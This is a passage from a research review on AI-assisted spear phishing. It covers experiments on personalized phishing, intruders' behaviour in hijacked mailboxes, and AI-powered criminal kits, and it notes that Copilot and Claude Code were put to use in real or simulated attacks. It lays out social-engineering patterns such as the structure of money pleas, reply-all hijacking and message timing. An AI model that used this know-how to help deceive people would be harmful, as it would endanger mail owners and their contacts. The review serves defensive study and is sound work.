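Heiding and colleagues also asked language models to judge 381 emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of the phishing emails, including all 51 AI-written messages from the experiment, and flagged no legitimate ones. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of those 51 messages.

The test is less informative about how Claude would do in a real inbox, because only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine mail would have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 18 messages, and most people would soon turn off a filter with that error rate. Claude also missed 19% of the ordinary phishing emails, which the researchers had expected to be easy to detect.

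When Claude explained its suspicions, it often pointed to the sender's address, as the human participants had. This cue would be missing from a message sent through a hijacked account or a misused agent. The commercial filters at the university in Braunschweig did far worse than Claude, flagging one of 3,949 test emails.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The main results look like a league table when they appear side by side, but they measure different things.

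| Experiment | Recipients | Outcome | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagatic and colleagues | Students, 2005 | Entered a valid password | Stranger: 16% | Friend: 72% |
| Benenson and colleagues | Students | Clicked | Email: 20% | Facebook: 42.5% |
| Galiopoulos and colleagues | University staff, 2023 | Entered data | Unfamiliar account: 0.2% | Supervisor: 10.0% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Paid volunteers | Clicked | Adapted spam: 12% | AI-personalized: 54% |
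| Czybik and colleagues | University staff, warned of a test | Clicked | Generic: 3.9% | AI-personalized: 10.0% |

The results in this table aren't directly comparable across studies because the participants differed. Heiding's volunteers had agreed to receive emails, while the Braunschweig staff had instructions not to click on anything suspicious, so the table doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was five times as persuasive as the small models used at Braunschweig. The Indiana students in 2005 had probably seen much less phishing than university staff had by 2023, so the 72% from Indiana doesn't prove that a friend is seven times as effective as a supervisor.

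Even in one workplace, the click rate depends heavily on the message. Galiopoulos and colleagues report eleven months of tests that one security team ran at their university. The monthly click rate ranged from 2.3%, for fake password resets and payment notices, to 26.6% in October, when half the emails seemed to come from supervisors. Comparisons within an experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments, especially when the researchers changed only the sender, as in the Indiana experiment.

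None of these rates measures financial loss, either. Heiding and colleagues wanted to estimate how profitable AI phishing would be, but found no credible figure for how often a click leads to a payment. They used rates from online marketing instead, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. Their profit estimates therefore depend heavily on the assumption that phishing clicks lead to payments about as often as marketing clicks lead to sales. Surveys provide even less direct evidence of losses. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), for example, people who knew the messages were simulated said what they would do with them.

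### What a mailbox might add

None of the personalization experiments used the target's own mailbox. The researchers in Indiana knew who the students' friends were, but not what they had been talking about. At Braunschweig, the software used details of people's work, but its messages came from a sender they didn't know. Galiopoulos and colleagues knew who supervised whom, which is closer to what an inbox agent could find out, but they sent the same few texts to thousands of people.

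Someone with access to a mailbox could combine these kinds of knowledge, for example by writing as a friend who really does owe the target a reply, about a trip the two are planning. This might fool more people than a friend's name alone, but in Indiana that was enough to fool almost three-quarters of the students, which leaves limited room for improvement. Mailbox access may help a scammer more by revealing whom to impersonate, since the public web often doesn't show whom someone trusts. To measure this benefit, researchers would need volunteers willing to hand over their mail and then be deceived with its contents.

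## Studies of how people judge messages: urgency, fit and wrong details

Field experiments record what people do, but they seldom show why. They are also hard to justify when the messages include personal details, because a fake email that mentions a real colleague and project could cause trouble at work. Some researchers instead tell people that the messages are tests and ask how they would react. They can then use details that would be too intrusive in a real inbox and ask participants to explain their answers.

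What people say they would do is a poor guide to what they actually do. Participants in a survey lose nothing by choosing wrongly, and they probably read more carefully than they would between meetings. Their answers can also stay the same when their behaviour changes. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which Jensen and colleagues gave 138 people at a university either strong or weak warnings about how vulnerable they were. The strong warnings didn't change people's stated intentions, but they made people better at avoiding phishing over the following weeks.

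Comparisons between messages in the same survey are more trustworthy, because the artificial setting affects all of them.

### Four levels of workplace detail

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia and colleagues surveyed 180 working adults in the United States. Participants gave their employer, job title and responsibilities, the first name of a coworker, and a project they shared with that coworker. GPT-4o used this information to write eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. A few emails were not generated, which left 1,436 ratings.

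| Level | Information given to GPT-4o | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Level 1, plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Level 3, plus a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the top level differed clearly from the lowest in how many people would open the link. The smaller increases at the two middle levels could be due to chance.

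The survey's percentages are not forecasts of how often people would click in practice. Participants chose to open the link in nearly a third of responses to the least detailed emails, whereas 3.9% of the staff at Braunschweig clicked on generic mail in their real inboxes. The survey participants knew they were reading phishing, so those who chose the link were presumably imagining how they would react if they didn't know.

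In 300 of the 358 emails at the top level, a named sender mentioned the participant's coworker. Participants would have opened the link in 47.3% of these. The published percentages imply that they would have opened it in only about 12 of the other 58 (21%). The extra details may therefore have made participants little more likely to open the link unless a named person mentioned the coworker. But 58 emails is a small sample, and the two sets may have differed in other ways because GPT-4o chose the senders.

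GPT-4o never posed as the coworker. Francia and colleagues had not told it to, and its safety training may have made it less likely to do so. Their survey therefore can't show how people would react to a detailed message that seems to come from someone they know.

As the emails became more detailed, fewer people chose to report them. Among those who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28%, while the share who would delete it rose from 14% to 20%. More people also chose to open the link, so reports fell from about 25% of all responses to about 16%. If people behave this way at work, detailed phishing could do harm even when the recipient doesn't click, because a deleted email gives the security team no warning that colleagues may be getting similar ones.

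### What participants noticed

Participants also explained what made their highest-rated and lowest-rated emails more or less convincing. The table counts their comments on each feature.

| Feature | Made the email more convincing | Made it less convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, favour or opportunity | 72 | 23 |
| Fit with the participant's work | 220 | 109 |
| Urgency | 43 | 39 |
| Tone and style | 152 | 174 |
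| Sender | 61 | 84 |
| Requested action | 38 | 123 |
| Channel | 4 | 58 |

Correct details about routine work made emails more convincing. One participant said that an email about scheduling got to them most because scheduling was such an important part of their job. Wrong details made emails less convincing. One email asked a participant for lesson plans, which they never wrote, and another mentioned a team that did not exist at the recipient's workplace. Vague emails also aroused suspicion, such as those that mentioned a conference without giving specifics. A wrong detail may be worse than none, because it gives the reader something they know to be false.

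The channel was almost always a reason for doubt. One participant expected a shared document to appear in Microsoft Teams, not in an email, and another expected a phone call about something so serious. These emails could be accurate about the person's job and still fail to convince because colleagues didn't communicate that way.

The comments show what people noticed, which may not be what influenced them. *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace* (Williams, Hinds and Joinson, 2018) combined test emails at one organization with focus groups at another. According to Hydari and colleagues' summary, employees in the focus groups said they relied on signs that the sender was authentic, but in the tests, authority and urgency raised clicks.

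### Messages based on social media

Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, studied phishing emails that AI models had written from people's public Instagram posts. They asked 70 people to rate how suspicious emails seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Half saw the AI-written emails and half saw real phishing emails from an industry database. Both groups also saw genuine emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about AI-written phishing.

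The AI emails averaged 2.75 for suspicion and the real phishing 4.44. People who saw the AI emails gave genuine emails 3.11, so they found the fakes slightly less suspicious. They were also less suspicious of AI emails that seemed more personalized (a correlation of −0.49) or whose sender seemed more credible (−0.44). These correlations don't prove that personalization caused the trust, since someone who already trusts an email may rate everything about it more favourably. Better writing may also explain much of the gap between the AI emails and real phishing, because one of the largest differences between them was how natural the language sounded.

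None of the raters was the person an email was written for, so they could judge whether a detail seemed personal but not whether it was true. This is a serious limitation because the AI emails typically named between 17 and 50 people, places and other things, most of them invented, and used only one or two details from the target's posts. A stranger would have no reason to question an invented friend or club, but the target might notice it immediately. The emails would probably have seemed more suspicious to their targets than to these raters.

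### Does urgency work on its own?

In *Engineered Persuasion*, 52.4% of participants' comments about urgency were favourable and 47.6% were unfavourable. Some participants thought a deadline made an email seem real or important, while others wondered why anyone would be rushing them.

Workplace tests also give conflicting results. De Bona and Paci (2020), in *A real world study on employees' susceptibility to phishing attacks*, tested 191 employees of an Italian company and found that more of them fell for urgency than for authority. Williams, Hinds and Joinson studied nine test emails sent to about 62,000 employees of a large British public body. Urgency and authority were both associated with more clicks, but authority had the stronger effect. Because there were only nine emails, other differences among them could explain that result.

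In a 2014 experiment, Wright and colleagues added different persuasion techniques to the same basic message and randomly assigned the versions to 2,624 students. Hydari and colleagues report that students were more likely to enter their passwords when the message used scarcity (something available only for a limited time or in limited numbers) and less likely when it used authority. The most effective technique was liking, which relies on people's willingness to help someone they feel warmly towards.

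*Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) found that urgency had the strongest effect of all the features tested. Average susceptibility, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.70 for emails with urgency cues and 0.53 for those without. However, adding more pressure does not always make an email more convincing. In one experiment covered in *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024), authority and scarcity together aroused the most suspicion, even in legitimate emails.

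These results don't settle whether the effect of urgency depends on a credible sender. The most useful data on that question come from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025). Over a year, the researchers sent more than 13,000 test emails to employees of 20 European companies with the same owner. They used 31 different emails and published each one's success rate, whether it was urgent, and whether it seemed to come from inside the company. An email succeeded if the recipient did something unsafe, such as clicking a link or entering data.

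Urgency made almost no difference overall, as success rates were about 5% for both urgent and other emails. But differences appear when the emails are divided by supposed sender. The averages below are calculated from the published rates and give more weight to emails that went to more groups of employees.

| Supposed sender | Urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | 8.1% (5 emails) | 5.6% (8 emails) |
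| Outside the company | 3.5% (8 emails) | 4.2% (10 emails) |

Urgent emails fooled employees more often than other emails when they seemed internal, and slightly less often when they seemed external. We would expect this if urgency strengthens a believable request but weakens a doubtful one. The evidence is weak, though, because the emails covered different topics and just two emails account for most of the urgent internal group's success. The emails also went out at different points in a year when training was making employees harder to fool.

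The results for individual emails suggest that combining more cues doesn't make an email much more effective. The most successful email fooled 36% of recipients, though only two of the 30 groups received it. It looked like a notification from Jira, a program for tracking work, and was not urgent. An email about unused holiday was personalized, urgent, authoritative and apparently internal, but fooled only 2.9% of recipients. A vague request for help, also personalized and apparently internal, fooled 0.8%.

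A threat seems to work better when it concerns something the target is already worried about. Goel and colleagues sent different phishing emails to 7,225 undergraduates. Hydari and colleagues report that an email threatening students' course registration got clicks from 37.3% of recipients, compared with an average of 13.3% across all the emails. Deception can also work without a threat. Hydari and colleagues also summarize an experiment by Tian and colleagues with 474 students, in which pleasant messages and messages that created uncertainty got more clicks. How emotionally arousing a message was made no significant difference.

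Urgency can evidently increase compliance, but not reliably. It probably helps most when the sender and the story already make sense to the recipient.

### Older adults and fake officials

The fake security alerts in the complaint records combine an official sender with an urgent story. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, tested this combination on 644 people in the Chicago area with an average age of 85.6. Participants didn't know it was an experiment. The researchers invented a government agency and contacted them by post, phone and, where possible, email about suspicious activity on a file linked to their Social Security and Medicare benefits.

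Most people (68.5%) neither answered the phone nor called the agency. Another 15.1% spoke to the caller but were skeptical, and 16.4% engaged without skepticism or gave personal information. This last group included 106 of the 203 people who spoke to the caller. Only 15 of the 106 had dementia, about the same proportion as among those who never engaged, so the scam worked mainly on people without serious cognitive problems.

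Yu and colleagues think a real agency's name would have fooled more people than the invented one did. Everyone heard the same alarming story, so the experiment can't show how many would have cooperated if the invented agency had made a calm request. But it does show that people can find a sender credible even when it is unfamiliar or doesn't exist.

Older people sometimes catch imposters by noticing what the imposters don't know. In Hong Kong interviews reported in *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, one person described a common scam in which the caller asks the target to guess who is speaking. This person considered the question a giveaway because real friends rarely ask it. Another got a call about winning a prize draw and pointed out that the organizers should already have the winner's name. A scammer with access to the target's mail could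 avoid some of these mistakes.

### Accuracy and timing

An inbox agent would probably help someone misusing it mainly by getting a few details right, and less by supplying a longer list of facts about the target. A mailbox can show what a person is working on this week, how informally they write to a colleague and whether the two ever discuss payments by email. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* used this sort of knowledge to spot fakes.

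Access to a calendar could also help an attacker choose when to send a message. Joinson, Williams and Morgan (2017) found that people were more likely to accept fake computer-update messages when interrupted during a demanding memory task. Wright and colleagues (2023) studied 133 employees in a university's finance division and found that they were more susceptible to test emails if their workgroup was under more time pressure, according to Hydari and colleagues. In both studies, the pressure came from people's own work, so a well-timed message might not need an urgency cue. Advice to be wary of urgent emails would offer little protection against such a message.

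A mailbox might reveal what kind of message its owner tends to fall for. Hydari and colleagues analyzed 17 tests on 19,341 university staff. They estimate that clicking on one test email raised the chance of clicking on the next by about 11 percentage points if the two used the same persuasion cues, and by about 4 points if the cues were entirely different. These estimates may be too high, because some people are more likely to click on anything, and that difference is hard to adjust for fully. Nobody has tested whether an agent could find such weaknesses by reading someone's old replies.

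An agent's mistakes could also give a deception away. If the agent missed a divorce, one of the errors Google warns of, its message could expose the sender as quickly as the request for lesson plans did. Email is also an incomplete record of a relationship. Two colleagues who once emailed every day may now use a chat app, so even an accurate email might seem odd.

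## What intruders did inside hijacked mailboxes

What criminals have done inside hijacked mailboxes is the best available guide to how a deceiver might use an inbox agent, because an intruder has much the same access as someone misusing an agent that can send mail. Most of the detailed records come from the 2010s, when intruders had to search and read the mail themselves.

### Twenty minutes per account

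*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) used Google's records to describe break-ins in which a person, not an automated program, went through the account. These were rare, at about nine a day for every million active users. The researchers excluded intruders who knew the victim personally, though a former partner, for example, might be better placed than any stranger to exploit the victim's relationships.

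The intruders mostly got passwords through phishing. When the researchers entered 200 decoy logins into phishing pages, someone tried to get into 20% of the accounts within 30 minutes and 50% within seven hours.

Intruders spent an average of three minutes judging an account's value and abandoned accounts that seemed worth too little. They relied mainly on Gmail's search box. "Wire transfer" made up 14.4% of searches and "bank" 11.9%. Financial terms on the researchers' list of searches, including some in Spanish and Chinese, made up about 55%. The list has no word for a relative, a friend or a boss. Only 5% of intruders opened the sent mail folder, an obvious place to see whom the owner writes to. Intruders also looked at the contact list to estimate how many people they could target.

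If the account looked promising, the intruder spent another 15 to 20 minutes exploiting it, most often by asking the owner's contacts for money. In the best-known version, the owner has supposedly been mugged on a trip abroad and needs a loan to get home. Bursztein and colleagues found that these pleas had the same basic parts:

- credible details that make the story believable
- distressing or apologetic language that arouses sympathy
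- a promise of quick repayment, so the contact seems to risk little
- a reason not to phone the owner, often that the phone was stolen
- a payment method that looks safe but is hard to trace or reverse

This pretext depends on a relationship, since few people would pay a stranger's hotel bill, but the intruder needs to know almost nothing about it. Intruders adapted the story to the owner's gender and location and sent it to everyone. In 65% of cases they sent no more than five messages, each to many people. Only 6% of cases had fewer than ten recipients, and those messages tended to be more customized. Bursztein and colleagues think some groups spent the extra time on customized messages because they expected them to earn more.

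Intruders also had to keep contacts from reaching the real owner, because collecting the money took at least two rounds of email. Some locked the owner out of the account, which also took away the contact list the owner would need to warn people. Others diverted replies to an address that looked like the owner's.

Bursztein and colleagues followed 3,000 accounts from the contact lists of hijacked accounts and 3,000 random active accounts for 60 days. Intruders hijacked the contacts' accounts at 36 times the rate of the random ones. The researchers conclude that hijackers choose their next phishing targets from the victim's contacts. A sample of 200 messages supports this, since 35% were phishing and the rest were pleas for money.

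However, the factor of 36 may overstate how much a familiar sender helped. People who know each other often share a university or employer, so the same phishing campaign can reach both of them directly. In a sample of phishing forms, more than 99% of the email addresses that victims entered ended in .edu, a domain used mostly by American universities.

### Phishing from work accounts

An intruder has more to gain from reading a work mailbox because it reveals payments. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, analyzed 113 million emails that employees of 92 organizations sent between April and October 2018. They found lateral phishing from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organizations. The researchers had chosen some organizations because of earlier reports of such attacks, but 10 of the 69 they picked at random also had at least one case in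 the seven months.

Ho and colleagues couldn't see what the intruders had searched for, so they compared the recipients of the phishing emails with the people the account's owner had written to in the previous 30 days.

| Whom the intruder wrote to | Hijacked accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with no close link to the owner or the organization | 63 | 40.9% |
| Colleagues in general, few of them recent contacts | 39 | 25.3% |
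| At least a third of the owner's recent contacts | 44 | 28.6% |
| Other organizations in the same industry | 2 | 1.3% |
| Unclear | 6 | 3.9% |

Even the 28.6% of intruders who targeted recent contacts may have known little about those people. An intruder could reach a third of an owner's recent contacts by copying addresses from the latest emails without reading the messages.

The messages were even less tailored. The researchers grouped them into 180 incidents, each with one sender and one subject line. Only 13 incidents (7%) had content specific to the recipient or organization, such as a reference to the company's 25th anniversary. Three addressed recipients by name. Most of the others mentioned a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account.

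Many of these intruders still made an effort. In 27 accounts, the intruder assured recipients who had questioned the email that it was genuine. In 30, the intruder deleted traces of the attack within seconds. Altogether, 31% did at least one of these things. They seem to have preferred to spend time on people who had already replied rather than on old mail.

### How often colleagues fell for it

Ho and colleagues had no record of who gave away a password, so they inferred when one hijacked account had led to another. They counted an account as taken over this way when an employee received a phishing email and the employee's account later sent phishing too. Either the two emails had to share a subject line or a linked website, or the employee had to have sent a reply that suggested they had been fooled. The second email also had to follow within two days or closely match the first. By this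 test, 17 of the 154 intruders (11%) took over a total of at least 23 more accounts.

The median was one new account taken over for every 542 colleagues contacted. That figure must cover only the 17 successful intruders, because the median for all 154 would be zero. Together, the 154 intruders took over 23 accounts among 41,740 colleagues, or about one in 1,800.

The true success rate was probably higher. The method misses any intruder who took over a colleague's account and quietly read the mail or changed an invoice. It also misses victims at other organizations and attacks that nobody noticed. It could occasionally overcount if an intruder had hijacked two accounts separately, but the missed cases probably matter more.

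In the university experiment with fake supervisor emails, about 10% of recipients entered data, more than fifty times the real intruders' rate of one in 542. Much of this gap must come from the stricter measure used for the real attacks, which counted only people whose accounts went on to send phishing. But the experimenters had also matched each employee with their own supervisor, while most of the real intruders wrote to people in bulk.

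### What the detector could miss

Ho and colleagues found some of the attacks with a detector that needs only an organization's past emails. For each new email, it counts the recipients and checks how closely they match any group that an employee wrote to in the past month. It also checks how popular the linked websites are, because phishers rarely get their pages onto well-known sites. Finally, it looks for about 150 phrases that are common in phishing. A machine-learning model trained on reported attacks combines these clues, with website popularity and the number of recipients accounting for about three-quarters of the total weight.

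In a test on 87 million emails, the detector caught 96 of 110 known incidents, including 49 that nobody had reported. It also raised just over 300 false alarms in four months, so about three in four alerts were wrong, but 82 of the 92 organizations had ten or fewer.

The detector would do much worse against deception that exploits a relationship. If an intruder sent one email without a link to someone the owner often writes to, almost nothing the detector measures would look unusual. The researchers' other source was reports from users and administrators, which are more likely to cover attacks that are easy to recognize. The 7% figure could therefore understate how common well-informed messages to one or two people were.

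### Decoy mailboxes

Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini (2016), in *What Happens After You Are Pwnd*, created 100 Gmail accounts for employees of an invented company. They filled the accounts with real business emails from Enron, changing the names and dates. They then leaked the passwords through public websites, criminal forums and password-stealing software, and watched the accounts for seven months. They sent all outgoing mail to a server they controlled, so it couldn't harm anyone.

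In 224 of the 326 visits, the intruder logged in and did nothing else. In 82 visits, the intruder looked for sensitive information, and in 36 they changed the password. Intruders sent mail from only eight accounts.

The researchers couldn't see what intruders searched for, so they looked for words that were unusually common in the emails intruders opened. "Bitcoin" came second and "family" third. One intruder had used the accounts to blackmail people exposed by the hack of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, and later visitors opened the drafts this intruder left behind. Those drafts explain the rank of "bitcoin", which never appeared in the original Enron emails. They may also explain the rank of "family", so it may not reflect an interest in relationships.

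In *Email Babel* (2017), Bernard-Jones, Onaolapo and Stringhini tested whether an unfamiliar language would deter intruders. They leaked 30 accounts in English, Romanian and Greek, half of which contained fake bank details, and monitored them for 15 days. Emails with bank details accounted for 30% of the recorded actions in the Greek accounts, compared with 13% in the English and 16% in the Romanian accounts. Intruders also spent the most time in the Greek accounts, although hardly any of them seemed to be in Greek-speaking countries.

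The researchers suspect that the intruders used online translation. If so, a cheap tool was enough to let them read emails in languages they didn't know. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only ten accounts per language and one persistent visitor could have been responsible for many of the actions.

Neither experiment can show how intruders treat real relationships. The accounts in *Email Babel* contained mostly newsletters. The invented employees in the larger experiment never received new mail, which may have made some intruders suspicious. An intruder who wrote to one of these employees' apparent friends would have received no reply.

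### AI that reads stolen mail

*AI-powered Phishing-as-a-Service* (Pieterse, 2026) examines two kits for managing stolen Microsoft 365 accounts. One uses AI to summarize an organization's invoices, business partners and payment approvals from a stolen mailbox. The other has no AI analysis but can forward emails that contain chosen keywords. Both can keep access after the owner changes the password, which gives an intruder more time to learn from the mail.

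The kit with AI analysis can also reply to everyone in an existing email conversation. Pieterse has no figures on how often this works, but considers it the kit's most dangerous way to send phishing emails because the message fits a discussion already under way.

Atos' *From prompt to phish* describes an AI component called Shikamaru that appears to map relationships in stolen mail, pick out valuable conversations and rank targets. EvilTokens, a criminal service that costs $1,500 plus $500 a month, estimates how much money is at stake in each mailbox and produces three fraud scenarios to suit it, according to Cisco Talos' *ARToken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365*, which draws on research by the security company Sekoia. The service uses Llama, Meta's open model family, and GPT-4o-mini, so criminals don't need the latest models for this work.

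Cisco Talos also recovered two emails from April 2026 that exploited a real business relationship. They appeared to come from an accounts contact at a Wisconsin contractor and asked accounts staff at one of its customers about unpaid invoices. Abnormal AI's *EvilTokens* reports that the service's phishing emails come from hijacked accounts, but these two failed every authentication check, so the scammers had probably forged the contractor's address. They might have learned about the relationship from a stolen mailbox or from another source.

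There is less evidence of what criminals do with the results. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* describes one case in which an intruder broke into nine Mexican government agencies and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analyze data from their servers, rather than from mailboxes. The intruder then used the analysis to direct Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the next stage of the attack.

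Microsoft describes a campaign in which intruders took over many accounts but concentrated on a few valuable ones. They used automated analysis of public profiles and company directories to find people in finance or senior management. Identifying people by their jobs requires much less knowledge than working out whom they trust.

An intruder may not need a criminal tool if the account's owner already has an AI assistant. In *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat*, testers at the security company Barracuda started with one employee's account and used Microsoft's Copilot to find targets and imitate the owner's writing style. They then took over the chief executive's account, where Copilot listed pending payments within seconds, and diverted a simulated payment of $247,500. The demonstration is good evidence that assistants save intruders time, but it was a controlled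 exercise by a company that sells email security, so it doesn't show how often real finance staff would be fooled.

### Why most intruders ignored relationships

Most of the intruders in the 2010s could have learned a great deal about their victims' relationships, but they made little use of the opportunity. One possible reason is the time it would have taken. An intruder who normally spent 20 minutes on an account and added an hour of reading would get through only a quarter as many accounts, so each would have to bring in four times as much money for the intruder to earn the same amount.

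Google's evidence fits this explanation. Five monitored hijackers kept to a daily timetable, with a shared lunch hour and little work at weekends. Intruders also had to act before the owner returned, and in a sample of 5,000 recovered accounts, half were back with their owners in less than 13 hours. If time was the main obstacle, AI has mostly removed it, because it can shorten the reading to seconds or minutes. At Braunschweig, AI also wrote personalized messages for about three cents each.

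Ho and colleagues suggest that intruders may have sent generic messages and ignored relationships because their templates were already profitable enough. They also suggest that phishers who once forged addresses may have moved to hijacked accounts because forgeries had become less effective. Those phishers would have wanted the account for its trusted address and had little interest in the mail inside. Ho and colleagues say their data can't settle the question.

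Generic fraud is still common now that AI is cheap. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026, and they were mostly low-effort, generic messages. In the next quarter, one automated campaign reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organizations in under three hours, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). These attacks are only weak evidence that generic messages are good enough, because many of the senders probably had no stolen mailbox to learn from.

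The new criminal tools somewhat support the labour explanation, since their developers presumably expect customers to want mailbox analysis. But an AI feature is cheap to add and may help sell a subscription even if few customers use it. The tools with the best-documented features search mainly for invoices, approvals and unpaid balances. If criminals start exploiting relationships more, they will probably begin with people who pay each other rather than friends and relatives.

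Researchers could test the two explanations by repeating Ho and colleagues' analysis on mail from 2026. If labour was the obstacle, targeted content should now appear in far more than 7% of incidents, and intruders should write to fewer people from each account. If templates were good enough, neither figure should have changed much. They would need a better way to find attacks aimed at one or two people, or they would miss the messages that matter most.

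Police who seize a kit's servers might find more direct evidence, such as records of which customers used the AI analysis, whom they wrote to afterwards and how much they stole from each account. Researchers could build decoy mailboxes with believable friends and colleagues, give them an AI assistant and see whether intruders ask it about people or only about money.

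## Measurements of what mail and calendars reveal about relationships

Researchers have measured how much mailboxes reveal about their owners' relationships, usually for harmless reasons such as finding out which employees work together in practice. The behaviour of the intruders of the 2010s doesn't show how much they could have learned about these relationships, because they mostly searched mailboxes for ways to get money.

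An agent with the narrowest access sees only metadata. Others may also see a calendar or read the text of messages, and the broadest products combine all of this with photos and the agent's own memory. There is good evidence on what metadata reveals about relationships and much less on what text reveals, and nobody seems to have measured what a calendar reveals. No published study seems to have given a language model real people's mailboxes and asked the owners whether it described their relationships accurately.

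### Colleagues and bosses in metadata

In *Email as Spectroscopy*, Tyler, Wilkinson and Huberman reconstructed many of the working groups at HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research arm, using only the names of senders and recipients. They started with a log of 878,765 emails from twelve weeks in 2002 and 2003. Excluding mail to or from outsiders and messages to more than ten people left 185,773 emails among 485 employees. They linked any two people who had exchanged at least 30 emails, with at least five in each direction.

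Their program found groups in this network by removing the links that acted as bridges between them. It worked out the shortest route between every pair of people and counted how many of these routes used each link. A link between two close-knit teams is part of many routes, because everyone on one side needs it to reach the other. The program removed the link used by the most routes, counted again and repeated this until the remaining groups contained no obvious bridges.

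The analysis found 66 groups, 49 of which lay entirely within one lab or unit. Some of the others were project teams that no organization chart would show, such as three people from different labs working on a printer's circuit board. The researchers showed 16 employees their groups, and all 16 recognized them. Six thought one person didn't belong, and seven thought one or two people were missing. The analysis took about two hours on a desktop computer of the time.

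*Human Communication Dynamics in Digital Footsteps* (Wuchty and Uzzi, 2011) tested how well email metadata identifies the relationships people report. It used about 1.5 million emails among 1,052 managers at a professional services company. The 31 managers in one office each listed up to nine colleagues who gave them work information or private advice, or whom they saw outside work. The most accurate of three counting methods compared a person's email count with each contact to their count with their most frequent contact. It found 75% of the listed relationships and wrongly identified 12% of the other pairs as relationships. Another method found 84% of the listed relationships but wrongly identified 23% of the other pairs.

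Reply times may help distinguish friends from other colleagues. Wuchty and Uzzi found that friends took an average of 6.8 hours to answer, professional contacts 10.8 hours and everyone else 49.2 hours. They conclude that friends write to each other less but reply faster. However, they compared the total amount of mail, and only a fifth of the listed relationships were friendships, so friends could have sent less mail in total even if each pair wrote just as often. Much of the difference in speed may also reflect how often people write to each other rather than how eagerly they answer, because the averages stayed in the same order (6.5, 12.2 and 71.1 hours) when the researchers shuffled the times of the emails at random.

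Metadata also reveals rank. Nurek and Michalski (2020), in *Combining Machine Learning and Social Network Analysis to Reveal the Organizational Structures*, trained software to tell managers from other staff at a Polish manufacturer and at Enron. The software used clues such as how many people someone wrote to, how much their contacts changed from month to month and how often they worked at weekends. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and weight each level of the hierarchy equally, so software can't score well by labelling everyone an ordinary employee.

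| Company | Task | Random labels | Best trained software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish manufacturer | Managers or other staff | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Polish manufacturer | Two levels of manager or other staff | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Enron | Managers or other staff | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Enron | Two levels of manager or other staff | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The software was fairly good at spotting managers but much worse at telling senior managers from junior ones. The Polish company had only 20 managers among 154 people, which left few examples to learn from. The software also needed some employees' ranks as input before it could estimate the rest.

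Barnes, Karan and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy*, found that email patterns varied with rank in the Internet Engineering Task Force, a largely volunteer body that sets technical standards for the internet. They collected 989,911 emails and analyzed those from mid-2012 to April 2021. The chairs of working groups made up 6% to 10% of active participants but started 30% to 50% of email threads. Area directors, who rank above the chairs, made up about 0.5% of participants and started 5% to 10% of threads. Ordinary participants sent more replies up the hierarchy than they got back.

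One result from Barnes and colleagues suggests that software using these patterns to guess someone's rank would sometimes confuse rank with influence, though they didn't test whether software could make such guesses. People who became area directors sent an average of 219 emails in the year before their appointment and 209 in the year after, so they were already behaving like leaders before they had the title. That confusion might not matter much to a deceiver, since colleagues may defer to an influential person whatever their title.

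These studies of groups and rank used the mail of a whole organization, while an inbox agent usually sees one person's. It can count how often the owner and a colleague write to each other, but it can't see how much that colleague writes to everyone else. The figures for rank probably overstate how well an agent could infer it from a single mailbox. An agent with access to shared mailboxes, or one that an employer has connected to everyone's mail, would come closer to those figures. Even with one mailbox, an agent limited to metadata could still tell whom the owner works with most.

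### Partners and relatives in metadata

The best evidence on partners comes from phones and social networks rather than email. *MetaPhone* (Mutchler, 2013) reports early results from a Stanford project in which volunteers installed an app that collected their phone metadata. The researchers compared the call and text records with the volunteers' relationship status on Facebook. Among people with a partner, the partner's number was the most called for over 60% and the most texted for over 70%.

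Phone companies have far larger records but may not know how two callers are related. *Link-centric analysis of variation by demographics in mobile phone communication patterns* examines 256,117 pairs of people in a European country who were each other's most frequent contact. It sorts the pairs by age difference and treats those less than 20 years apart as peers, which puts a married couple in the same category as two close friends.

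In *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013) studied about 1.3 million Facebook users who had named a partner on their profile. They hid the partner's identity and used the connections between users to try to pick that person out from the user's friends. Every user had at least 50 friends, so a random guess would have been right at most 2% of the time.

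Backstrom and Kleinberg tried to identify Facebook users' romantic partners from their networks of friends. They did better with dispersion, a measure of how far a friend's connections extend across separate parts of the user's life, than by choosing the friend who shares the most mutual friends with the user. Choosing by mutual friends was right only 24.7% of the time. It tends to pick someone from a large, tightly connected group such as a workplace or a university class.

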